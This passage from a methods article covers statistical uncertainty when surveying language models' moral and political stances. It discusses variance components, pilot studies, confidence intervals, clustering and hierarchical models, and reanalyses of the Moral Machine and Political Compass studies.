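Messing then projected the standard error of the overall safety rate for 360 designs. The usual design has one prompt, one judge and one call per answer. Three prompts and three judges would cut its standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. The full experiment would cut it by only another 3 percent, at 120 times the cost. Starting from the full experiment, doubling the number of answers would reduce the error variance by 38.7 percent, and adding five more repeats by less than 0.1 percent. Using a single judge would roughly double the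 variance.

These results support the general advice to repeat each prompt only a few times, but wording's small share is less likely to carry over to moral dilemmas. Safety ratings are a kind of normative verdict, but 94 percent of them were "safe" and the judges agreed unanimously on most answers, so few items were close enough to a tie for wording to matter. Messing also reworded only the instructions to the judges, not the material they judged, whereas the largest effects on moral verdicts came from rewording the story. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions as close rephrasings, so he describes his estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound. A survey that records a choice between A and B also needs no judges, and removing their 44 percent from the total would raise wording's share even if its effect stayed the same.

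His test on MMLU shows why a small share can still matter. With 200 questions, he simulated three ways of using the same budget: three repeats of one prompt, one call per question with one prompt, and a mix chosen by the D-study. The first two stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions. Beyond that point, the D-study's mix included more prompts, and its typical error was about half that of the usual single-prompt approach.

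Prompt effects, both general and model-specific, made up only 2 percent of the variance in single answers, or about 0.0029. With one prompt, all of that variance remains in a model's average score, while averaging over 200 questions reduces the sampling variance from 0.028 to 0.00014. Using five prompts divides the prompt variance by five and its standard error by 2.2, which fits the improvement Messing found.

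However, the five prompts in this test probably included the faulty one that Messing excluded from his main analysis. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging out one bad prompt, which a researcher could also have found by reading the replies.

### Running a pilot

A pilot is a small crossed experiment that supplies the variance components for the main study. Messing recommends at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, or 450 calls, for usable estimates. To test how well a pilot works, he used a small part of a large set of political ideology ratings to predict the precision of the full set. When the judges compared pairs of texts, the predicted variance was within 5.8 percent of the full study's. When they rated texts from 1 to 5, it was 25.5 percent too low. Both pilots ranked the main sources of variance correctly, but the test was fairly easy because each pilot was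 part of the data it was used to predict.

For a moral survey, the procedure could go as follows.

1. **State the claim and the precision it needs.** Decide whether the claim concerns one dilemma, the average of a fixed set, or all dilemmas of a kind, and how large a standard error it can tolerate.

2. **Cross everything that might matter.** Take 30 dilemmas at random from the survey, write three paraphrases of each, and combine them with ten shared instructions, both orders and two draws. This takes 3,600 calls. Two draws are the minimum for separating interactions from sampling noise, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, also points out.

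3. **Use the same model, settings and response form as in the main study.** In Messing's ideology ratings, differences between texts made up 72 percent of the variance with the five-point scale. With paired comparisons, no single source made up more than about a third. In his simulations, variance estimates from one kind of model also predicted another's precision poorly, with errors of 55 percent or more.

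4. **Estimate the components.** These are the variances for dilemmas, instructions, dilemma by instruction, paraphrases and sampling, along with the average signed effect of order. Ambiguous and obvious dilemmas need separate estimates. A component can be left out if it makes no difference to the design or the conclusion.

5. **Allow for error in the estimates.** Even with unlimited draws and normally distributed effects, the variance estimated from ten instructions falls between 0.3 and 2.1 times the true value 95 percent of the time. The paraphrase variance is more reliable, at 0.7 to 1.4 times, because the pilot averages it over 30 dilemmas.

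6. **Collect the main data in batches.** After each batch, recalculate the standard error and stop when it reaches the target.

The fifth step matters most for a claim about one dilemma, because the pilot's variance estimate cannot be averaged over others. Suppose the estimate of 0.033 came from ten wordings of Maria's story. The true variance could plausibly lie between 0.016 and 0.11. With five draws per order, reaching a standard error of 0.05 would then take between 15 and 53 wordings, so the pilot gives only a rough idea of how many are needed.

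The researcher can deal with this uncertainty by collecting in batches and checking the standard error as she goes. For one dilemma, she divides the variance of the observed wording means by the number of wordings, then takes the square root. The result covers both wording and sampling variation, because the observed means already contain the sampling noise. For the four invented wordings, the variance of the overall mean is 0.0433 / 4 = 0.0108 and the standard error is 0.10, so she needs more wordings.

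A researcher should set a minimum of perhaps ten wordings before she begins, since the first few may agree by chance and make the standard error look too small. After that, she should stop when the standard error is small enough, whatever the verdict. If she kept adding wordings until the stance was clearly above or below 0.5, she would sometimes stop at a chance deviation and report a leaning the model doesn't have.

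## How to build a confidence interval

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate. If many researchers repeated a study and each calculated a 95 percent interval, about 95 percent of their intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is called the interval's coverage. The true value depends on the claim. It may be the verdict rate for one exact prompt, the average over the wordings a researcher used, or the average over all wordings like them. The same verdicts give very different intervals for these three claims.

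### Three intervals from the same draws

Suppose again that each rate in the invented table about Maria's silence comes from ten draws. The model then answered "permissible" in 44 of 80 calls. The naive interval treats these calls as 80 independent yes/no results:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 80) = 0.55 ± 0.11, or 0.44 to 0.66.

That would be right if the researcher had written 80 wordings and used each one once. She wrote four and used each one 20 times, so if one happens to be harsh, it shifts 20 verdicts together.

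For a claim about wordings in general, the sample is therefore the four wording means, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Their standard deviation is 0.208, so their average has a standard error of 0.208 / √4 = 0.104, as before. The researcher multiplies this by 3.18, the t value for three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of wordings), instead of 1.96, because a standard deviation from only four values is often too small.

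The interval is 0.55 ± 0.33, or 0.22 to 0.88. It assumes that the wordings are an independent sample from the pool and that their means are roughly normally distributed.

More draws per prompt would barely narrow this interval. With 100 draws instead of ten, the expected margin falls from 33 points to 29, and further draws leave it at about 29. Spreading the same 80 calls over more wordings would narrow the interval much more, partly because the t value also falls.

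| Wordings | Draws per order | Expected 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | ±33 points |
| 8 | 5 | ±19 points |
| 20 | 2 | ±14 points |
| 40 | 1 | ±12 points |

If her claim covers only the four wordings she wrote, differences between them are no longer error. She needs only the sampling variance within the eight prompts, 0.211 / 80, which gives an interval of 0.45 to 0.65. The naive interval is slightly wider because it also counts differences between wordings and between orders as noise.

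| Claim about | What varies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 with "permissible" first | 10 draws | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| These four wordings in both orders | 80 draws | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| All wordings like these in both orders | 4 wordings and their draws | 0.22 to 0.88 |

A confidence interval can describe a model's results on the dilemmas tested or on the wider population of similar dilemmas. The US standards agency NIST published a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation, NIST AI 800-3, in February 2026. Its announcement, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual interval, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too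 wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the fixed set but not in the wider population.

The analyst of a moral survey chooses whether to treat the dilemmas as fixed or random, and makes the same choice separately for the wordings. For the claim "This model judged these 100 dilemmas leniently, however they are phrased", the dilemmas are fixed and the wordings are random.

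### Unanimous verdicts and small samples

The interval for wording 1 in the table does not come from the usual normal formula, which would run from 0.71 to 1.09. It is a Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p̂ from n draws is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval's limits always lie between 0 and 1. If all n draws give the same verdict, the interval for that verdict's share runs from n/(n + z²) to 1. For ten identical verdicts at 95% confidence (z = 1.96), that is 0.72 to 1.

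Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated data sets of 3 to 100 independent questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal formula for large samples.) Even with 100 questions, the normal 95 percent intervals covered the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from a simple bootstrap, which resamples the data, also covered it too rarely. Wilson intervals did well, and so did Bayesian intervals that initially treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After ten identical verdicts, the Bayesian interval for the rate of that verdict is 0.72 to 0.998.

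Bowyer and colleagues drew the simulated rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which favours that method. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as the normal intervals. For surveys with more than two verdicts, such as those using the Reddit forum's five, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives a similar Bayesian formula for any number of categories.

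Neither kind of interval makes up for having too few wordings. Suppose the model answers "permissible" in all 80 calls. A Wilson interval on the calls runs from 0.95 to 1, which is reasonable for the four wordings used. But if one in five of all possible wordings completely reversed the verdict, a random set of four would miss all such wordings 41 percent of the time. The t interval would have zero width, because the four means are identical. A cautious researcher can count each wording as a single result, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.51 to 1 for four out of four. Libert and colleagues found pairs of paraphrases with almost opposite, nearly unanimous verdicts, so this much caution may be warranted.

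### Clustering by dilemma or by template

Benchmark researchers have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. In *Adding error bars to evals* (2024), Miller suggested clustered standard errors for this, as Bowyer and colleagues explain. A cluster is a group of results that may shift together. To calculate the standard error, the researcher adds up the deviations of each cluster's results from the overall mean and squares each sum. She then adds the squares, takes the square root of the total and divides by the number of results.

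With the four invented wordings as clusters, the sums are 20 × 0.25 = 5, then 1, −1 and −5. Their squares add up to 52, so the standard error is √52 / 80 = 0.090. This is lower than the 0.104 from the wording means because the basic formula does not correct for having few clusters. Multiplying 0.090 by 1.96 gives an interval of 0.37 to 0.73. If wording means are normally distributed, an interval built this way from four wordings covers the true stance only about 81 percent of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that clustered intervals were too narrow in small data sets. Multiplying the variance by 4/3 and using the t value instead of 1.96 gives the earlier interval of 0.22 to 0.88.

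In a survey where each dilemma has its own paraphrases, clustering by dilemma accounts for the variation within each dilemma from both paraphrases and draws. If every dilemma gets the same number of calls, the researcher can average the results for each dilemma and calculate a t interval from those averages. If several dilemmas are variants of one scene, as in Li and colleagues' study, the scene should be the cluster.

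Shared instruction templates need more care because each one affects every dilemma. The invented survey uses 100 dilemmas, five templates, both orders and one draw of each prompt. Its variance components are 0.04 for dilemmas, 0.003 for templates and 0.03 for the interaction between dilemmas and templates.

- The variance of the dilemma means, divided by 100, is 0.00067 on average. It contains nothing about the general template effect, because all the dilemmas share the same five templates.
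- The variance of the template means, divided by five, is 0.00087. It contains nothing about the choice of dilemmas.
- Both figures contain the interaction and the sampling noise, which together come to 0.00027.

Two-way clustering adds the variance from clustering by dilemma (0.00067) to the variance from clustering by template (0.00087) and subtracts their overlap (0.00027) once, which gives 0.00127. The standard error is the square root of this total, 3.6 points, compared with 2.6 for clustering by dilemma alone and 3.0 for clustering by template alone. The researcher can estimate the overlap from what remains in each dilemma–template average after subtracting the dilemma's mean and the template's mean.

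The method relies on having many dilemmas and many templates. With five templates, a standard approximation gives the combined variance only about eight degrees of freedom. This makes the 95 percent margin 8.2 points, compared with 7.0 using the normal multiplier of 1.96. In very small surveys, the subtraction can produce a negative variance. The larger of the two one-way variances is then a safer choice.

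If a confidence interval leaves out variation between templates, adding dilemmas lowers its coverage, because the interval narrows while the error from the choice of templates stays the same. This happened to naive intervals in Messing's simulations.

### Resampling dilemmas and wordings

A bootstrap imitates the repetition of a study by drawing new samples from the data. For a survey with shared templates, the steps are:

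1. Pick as many dilemmas as the survey has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Pick the templates in the same way, and use this one selection for every dilemma.
3. For each dilemma and template, keep both orders. Within each order, pick draws with replacement.
4. Average the results with equal weight for the two orders.
5. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

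The researcher skips the first step if her dilemmas are fixed and the second step if her templates are fixed. If each dilemma has its own paraphrases, she picks them separately for each dilemma. If the dilemmas share templates, picking templates separately for each dilemma would be a serious mistake, because template shifts that affect the whole survey would then cancel across dilemmas.

Resampling only the draws gives an interval that applies only to the exact prompts used, and running more repetitions doesn't change that. If she has already resampled dilemmas or templates, resampling the draws as well counts some sampling noise twice, because the averages she picked already contain it. She therefore needs the third step when everything else is fixed, but can usually skip it otherwise. In the invented survey, the first two steps alone would give an average standard error of about 4.0 points,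 slightly more than the correct 3.6.

The bootstrap requires many levels of each random facet, although it does not require normally distributed effects. Resampling the four invented wordings of Maria's story gives an interval of 0.375 to 0.725. Resampling the draws as well widens it to roughly 0.35 to 0.75. Both are much narrower than the t interval of 0.22 to 0.88. No resample can contain a wording harsher than the harshest of the four, and most contain fewer than four different wordings.

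### Logistic mixed models

A mixed model estimates all the effects at once, some as fixed numbers and others as random draws from a distribution. For the survey with shared templates, a logistic version is

log-odds of "permissible" = overall level + order effect + D + I + DI.

D, I and DI are the effects of the dilemma, the template and their interaction, now on the log-odds scale. The model treats them as normally distributed and estimates their variances. Order has a single fixed effect, though the researcher can let that effect vary by dilemma.

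NIST used mixed models to analyze results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a set of language models scored about 83 percent on average on two tasks from one benchmark. Results for each question were steadier on the task about tables than on the task about logical fallacies, but they differed more from one question to another.

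The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. In a survey that mixes obvious dilemmas with ambiguous ones, verdict rates cluster near 0 and 1, and the dilemma effects are far from normally distributed. It is better to fit the two kinds separately. Leaving out the interaction is another common error. It makes the interval for a dilemma too narrow, because repeated draws of one prompt then count as independent evidence about that dilemma.

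Unanimous verdicts cause less trouble here than in a direct conversion to log-odds, but only if wording is a random effect. If wording is a fixed effect, a wording with 20 identical verdicts has an infinite estimate. With a random effect, the model pulls the estimate towards those of the other wordings, by an amount that depends on the estimated variance between wordings. That variance is unreliable when there are only four wordings. Many programs treat it as exact and multiply the standard error by 1.96, so the interval is again too narrow.

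The overall level, which is in log-odds, also needs to be converted into a stance. Suppose a typical wording has log-odds of 1.39 (a rate of 0.8), and the wordings vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. The average rate over all wordings is about 0.74, because a shift in log-odds towards 1 changes the rate less than an equal shift towards 0. Converting the overall level directly would therefore overstate how far the stance lies from 0.5. Instead, the researcher should calculate the rates for many simulated wordings in both orders, average them, and repeat this over the uncertainty in the fitted values.

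### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model can use the same equation, with a prior distribution for every unknown, including how much wordings vary. Combining the priors with the data gives a posterior distribution, and the middle 95 percent of the posterior for the stance is a credible interval. If the model and the priors are right, the stance lies in this interval with 95 percent probability.

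*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for hierarchical Bayesian models, developed at the UK government's AI Security Institute. It suits moral surveys because it allows for nested data, such as several draws from each prompt and several prompts for each dilemma. The credible interval also reflects uncertainty about the variances, and the variance estimates cannot be negative.

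With few wordings, however, the prior matters a lot. A rough calculation for the four invented wording means, using normal approximations, gives these intervals for two different priors:

| Prior for the standard deviation between wordings | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 50 points equally likely | about 0.25 to 0.85 |
| Probably small, with a two-in-three chance of less than 10 points | about 0.38 to 0.72 |

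The second prior could be reasonable if earlier surveys had found only small wording effects. Without such evidence, the narrower interval mostly reflects the researcher's assumption. She should publish the prior and at least one alternative. With dozens of wordings, the two intervals would be almost the same.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with naive intervals and with bootstraps that resample single items or whole clusters. Methods that ignored how the data were grouped could produce spurious differences between models. On a benchmark for AI agents, the Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This is good evidence that the Bayesian estimates are stable, but they could still be inaccurate,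 because a prior steadies estimates even when it is wrong.

For one dilemma with equal numbers of draws, the t interval on wording means is hard to improve on, because it needs few assumptions and is easy to check. Mixed and Bayesian models are more useful when prompts have unequal numbers of valid replies, or when the researcher wants intervals for many dilemmas and can use each dilemma to help estimate how much wording matters in the others.

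### When the variance components are uncertain

A source can have an effect even when the estimate for its component is zero. Suppose the four wordings had means of 0.62, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.48, each from 20 draws, and order made no difference. The variance of these means is 0.004, while sampling alone would produce about 0.013. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a negative estimate, which most researchers replace with zero. But a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation between wordings would run from 0 to about 20 percentage points.

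If the researcher builds her interval using an estimated wording variance of zero, it leaves out uncertainty from wording even though her claim covers all wordings. She can instead use the average wording variance from other dilemmas of the same kind, or report how wide the interval would be if the wording variance were at its upper limit.

Even a huge number of calls does not solve this problem if one facet has few levels. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and unnecessary refusals. The models answered either directly or inside one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a question among several calls. Gringras then asked how well the models' average safety scores would generalise to other scaffolds and benchmarks.

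The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. It came from only five models because the sixth had no usable results on one benchmark. The estimate also depended heavily on its inputs.

| Data | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | 0.25 | 0 to 0.88 |
| Without the benchmark on flattery | 0.58 | 0 to 0.87 |
| Before exclusions | 0.00 | 0 to 0.75 |
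| All six models, with a method that allows missing results | 0.37 | 0 to 0.89 |

The thousands of answers made each model's score on each benchmark precise, but five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models in general differ. Gringras calculated the intervals by resampling the five models. A random resample contains only 3.4 different models on average, so the intervals are themselves rough. His conclusion that the data do not support a single composite safety score as a basis for releasing a model does not depend on the intervals' exact limits.

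He projected a coefficient of 0.51 for a larger study with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, but he calculated it from the same uncertain components, so the projection is uncertain too. A moral survey that ranks five models would have the same problem, however many dilemmas it included. The researcher should therefore give an interval for the coefficient and for any projection from it.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

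If two models answer the same prompts, the researcher can subtract their rates prompt by prompt, which removes any wording effect the models share. In the table below, invented model A has the same wording means for Maria's silence as before, and two more invented models have equal averages. All the rates now come from 100 draws per prompt.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C | A − B | A − C |
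|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both average differences are 0.15. For A and B, the four differences have a standard deviation of 0.041, so the standard error is 0.020 and the interval is 0.09 to 0.21. Model A is clearly more lenient than model B. For A and C, the standard deviation is 0.235 and the interval is −0.22 to 0.52, so other wordings could easily reverse the two models' ranking.

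The difference lies in the interaction between model and wording. Models A and B both become stricter from one wording to the next, while model C does not follow that pattern. Pairing removes the effect that the models share but keeps the interaction. For W wordings and R draws per order, the error variance of the difference is

2 × model-by-wording variance / W + (sampling variance of A + sampling variance of B) / (2WR).

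A single wording is not enough, even when two models are compared on the same prompt. In Messing's test of safety ratings, the general effect of wording contributed less than half a percent of the variance of the average rating, but the interaction between wording and the rating model contributed 12.4 percent. Comparing two rating models with one prompt would have removed only the general effect.

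*Don't Pass@k* recommends declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals do not overlap. That rule is too strict for paired data. The separate intervals for A (0.22 to 0.88) and B (0.05 to 0.75) overlap over most of their length, even though A had the higher rate for every wording and the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Clustering standard errors can narrow an interval for the same reason. When Gringras adjusted his standard errors to account for the same questions appearing in every scaffold, 13 of 54 comparisons became statistically significant and none lost significance.

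Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. He divides the variance of a score difference into prediction noise, which comes from sampling new answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, he gives these approximate figures for a model with an accuracy near 50 percent:

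| Method | Smallest statistically significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired scores, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired scores, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging help most together. Similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the data noise. What remains is usually mostly prediction noise, which averaging over more draws reduces.

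This is consistent with the advice to add wordings before draws, because Wang's questions have correct answers and his breakdown of the noise has no separate term for wording. If a survey used only one template, its interval would leave out the interaction between model and wording, however many draws the researcher averaged. Which of the two noises is larger also depends on the settings. On a test of code understanding, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, though their total was about the same.

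Pairing may help less with ambiguous moral dilemmas. It makes the estimated difference between two models more precise when their leanings are positively correlated across dilemmas, but the leanings of Scherrer and colleagues' two clusters of models were at most weakly correlated. If the correlation is near zero, pairing adds almost no precision, and if it is negative, the estimate is less precise than it would be with separate sets of dilemmas.

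Subtracting sampling noise is even more important for paired data, because the real variation in the differences can be small. With five answers per question on a mathematics test, Wang's estimate of the paired data noise had a typical error of 70 percent without this correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The variance of the averages from five repeats of a whole survey is no substitute, because it measures only sampling noise and does so imprecisely. In an example with 100 evenly balanced questions, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on the spread of answers within each question.

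With enough draws and wordings, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, such as the one in Wang's example of two models with true rates of 60 and 61 percent on every question. A researcher should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Gringras chose 2 points, and called a scaffold equivalent to direct questioning if the 90 percent interval for the difference lay between −2 and 2 points. By this test, a scaffold in which several model calls work together was equivalent to direct questioning on the average over all four benchmarks. However, it lowered the score on the bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised the score on the truthfulness benchmark by 4.1.

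## How single-prompt studies misstate a model's stance

A researcher who tests a model with only one prompt can't calculate an uncertainty interval that includes variation between wordings. If she still reports her result as the model's stance, she may put the model on the wrong side of the question, misjudge how strongly it leans, claim too much precision, or report a difference between two models that another prompt would reverse.

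### The four errors in invented numbers

In the invented table about Maria's silence, wording 1 with "permissible" first has a verdict rate of 0.9. A researcher who samples that prompt 100 times will report about 0.9, with a 95 percent interval of 0.84 to 0.96. Another who samples wording 4 with "not permissible" first 100 times will report about 0.1, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.16. Both estimates are accurate for their own prompts, but the model's stance over all eight prompts is 0.55.

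The second researcher misidentifies which side the model favors. This could easily happen, since three of the eight invented rates are below 0.5 and a fourth is exactly 0.5. The first researcher identifies the correct side but overstates how strongly the model favors it, describing a near-even split as a nine-to-one verdict.

Both intervals are also too narrow if readers take them to describe the stance. If the researchers had sampled each of the eight prompts 100 times and observed exactly the rates in the table, only two intervals, the ones around 0.5 and 0.6, would contain 0.55, and with 1,000 samples per prompt, none would.

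The fourth error needs a second model. Call the model in the invented table model A, and let an invented model D have the opposite reaction to order. For wording 2, the rates of "permissible" are:

| | "Permissible" first | "Not permissible" first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A researcher who always prints "permissible" first and makes 100 draws per model will find model A more lenient than model D by 40 points, with an interval of 28 to 52. With the other order, she would find model D more lenient by the same amount. Averaged over both orders, the two models are equally lenient, so giving both the same prompt did not make the comparison fair. Real models can differ in this way, as the Gemini and Claude models did on Huang's yes/no questions. Gausen and colleagues (2026), cited by Libert and colleagues, found that phrasing can matter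 even more than the choice of model when measuring how often models disclose that they are AI.

### The Moral Machine study

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) generated 50,000 such scenarios and put them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2, and put 10,000 of them to GPT-4. Every scenario followed the same instruction, which asked whether Case 1 or Case 2 was "better for autonomous driving".

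The scenarios varied nine characteristics, including the number of people, their age, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. Takemoto calculated how much each one changed the probability that the model would spare a group. Most of the models, like most people, favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Takemoto also concluded that the two OpenAI models came closest to human preferences and that models may make more uncompromising decisions than people do.

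Oh and Demberg reproduced the Llama 2 results almost exactly, then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always either chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its preferences on the nine characteristics almost entirely reversed.

The reversal was suspicious because a model that always picks the second option should show no preferences if the two sides of each characteristic appear equally often in both positions. Oh and Demberg checked the program that generated the scenarios and found that it had not placed the sides evenly. For six characteristics, one side appeared in Case 1 three times as often as in Case 2. For two more, passengers versus pedestrians and swerving versus staying on course, each side always appeared in the same position. Only obeying versus breaking the law was split evenly.

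With uneven placement, a preference for a label can pass for a moral preference. Let s be the share of scenarios in which one side, such as the larger group, is in Case 1, and let q be the probability that the model picks Case 1 whatever it contains. The probability of picking that side minus the probability of picking the other is then

(2s − 1)(2q − 1).

A model that always picks the second option shows an apparent preference of zero if s is 0.5 and 50 points if s is 0.75. For the two characteristics with fixed places, it shows an apparent preference of 100 points.

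Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios with even placement and ran them on seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two versions of a small open model, OLMo, picked Case 2 in 96 and 99 percent of scenarios and showed almost no preference on many characteristics. GPT-4 picked Case 1 in 36 percent of its valid answers. By the formula, a label preference of that size could have shifted six of GPT-4's original results by about 14 points and two by about 29. GPT-3.5 split its answers almost evenly, so its results should have shifted by no more than 3 points.

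The larger models had clearer preferences than the small ones, but these preferences differed substantially from the original results on many characteristics. Uneven placement can't fully explain the differences for GPT-3.5. Another possible cause is temperature, which Oh and Demberg set to 0.6 throughout, while Takemoto used each model's default.

### Which conclusions survived

Balanced scenarios remove the advantage that a favoured label gives to one side, but they don't show whether a model keeps its preference when the prompt is reworded. Oh and Demberg therefore tested four downloadable models on 16 versions of each new scenario, made by crossing the two kinds of label with changes to the order, punctuation and instruction.

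Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6 percent of scenarios. For the other three, the figure was between 0 and 1.3 percent. These figures understate how consistent the models are across versions, because Oh and Demberg compared single sampled answers. Even a model that ignored the changes completely, with a verdict rate of 0.94 on every version, would give 16 matching answers only 37 percent of the time.

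The prompt's format clearly affected Llama 3.1 70B's answers. Changing the punctuation between the instruction and the scenario altered about 11 percent of them, though resampling could account for much of that. Printing the label "Case 2" before "Case 1" altered 37 percent.

The model was most consistent in saving more lives and in saving humans over pets. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, showed the same two preferences more weakly, and the two small Llama models showed no reliable preference on any characteristic. So two of Takemoto's main findings kept their direction in at least one large model. Oh and Demberg did not test the GPT models on the reworded prompts, so the evidence for those models comes only from balanced scenarios with the original instruction.

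Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier claims "cannot be upheld" and that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The first conclusion is too sweeping for preferences about numbers and species, though it seems right for finer ones such as fitness. The second doesn't follow from changed answers alone, because a model could weigh the facts sensibly and still strongly prefer one label in close cases. The models also did not simply misread the task. When one case killed people and the other spared them, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them more than 99 percent of the time with the "Case" labels and 94 percent with the letters.

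*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 preferred to save fewer people, whereas Takemoto had found that it preferred to save more. The later study used the Moral Machine's own texts and did not mention autonomous driving in its instruction. The researchers suspected that the instruction caused the difference but did not test this, so the different scenario texts could equally be the cause.

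More recent work still relies on one prompt. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) gave 75 model configurations identical prompts and measured how far their nine preferences were from human preferences. A model with ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) was on average 21 percent closer.

Label preference may explain part of this trend. If the options are balanced, a model that always picks the same label shows no preference on any characteristic, so its distance from people is large whatever its moral leanings. If label preferences fade as models grow, this distance will shrink even if nothing else changes. The distortion could be greater with unbalanced options, and the paper does not mention rebalancing them. Takemoto expects the direction of the trend to hold under other prompts. That is plausible, since Oh and Demberg found that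 the largest of their four models was the steadiest. But rerunning every scenario in both orders would show how much of the trend reflects moral preferences.

### Right direction, wrong strength

Research on political values produced a similar dispute. The Political Compass Test asks people how far they agree with 62 statements and places them on two scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They used ten nearly identical opening questions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and the same question with "view" in place of "opinion".

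Both models fell in the libertarian left quarter of the chart with every version of the prompt, but their positions within it varied widely. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. Each model's two most distant positions were farther apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same test in 2020.

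A single-prompt study would thus have been right that these models leaned left and libertarian, but its estimate of how far they leaned would have been unreliable. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Rozado (2024) also found that models' political leanings kept the same direction across different tests.

Answers to single statements were less stable than the totals. Mistral's answers reversed between versions on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5's on 23. Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which can turn a small shift near a tie into a full reversal, so these counts don't show how far the underlying rates moved.

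They also found that the answer options created some of the apparent opinions. When the prompt listed the four options but did not require the model to choose one, every model gave many replies that the test could not score. In 95 percent of a sample of these replies, the model said it could not hold an opinion. Requiring a choice produced scorable answers from some models, but hardly ever from either version of GPT-4. The two models in the paraphrase experiment complied most readily with this requirement, and both are now old, so that experiment is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current models behave.

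### Three views of what the average means

If single prompts mislead, averaging over many is the obvious remedy. Researchers disagree about what the average describes.

On one view, a model has an underlying stance that can't be observed directly, and each wording measures it with some error. Psychologists treat questionnaires about human attitudes the same way. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 15 models, using nine statements from a scale of utilitarian attitudes. The statements concern either harming some people for the greater good or helping everyone impartially, even when that requires personal sacrifice. The researchers used six versions of the instructions and collected ten answers per version. Some versions reversed the answer scale so that a bias towards one end would cancel out.

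The evidence that a model has a hidden leaning is strongest when its average answer predicts answers outside the original test. Marraffini and colleagues repeated their test on nine models with 90 new statements. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than one point on the seven-point scale between the old average and the new one. Huang found that ratings agreed with free-text verdicts, which also supports a hidden leaning because the two kinds of answer take quite different forms.

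But any set of numbers has an average, whether or not it reflects a real leaning. Marraffini and colleagues treated 25 of their 30 averages as meaningful and dropped the other five because the answers varied too much. They chose the cut-off by looking at the results, and a stricter one would have left fewer leanings. Most of Wasson and colleagues' averaged rankings matched none of the rankings they had averaged, which also fits poorly with this view. If wordings only added error to one underlying ranking, at least some of the separate rankings should have come close to it.

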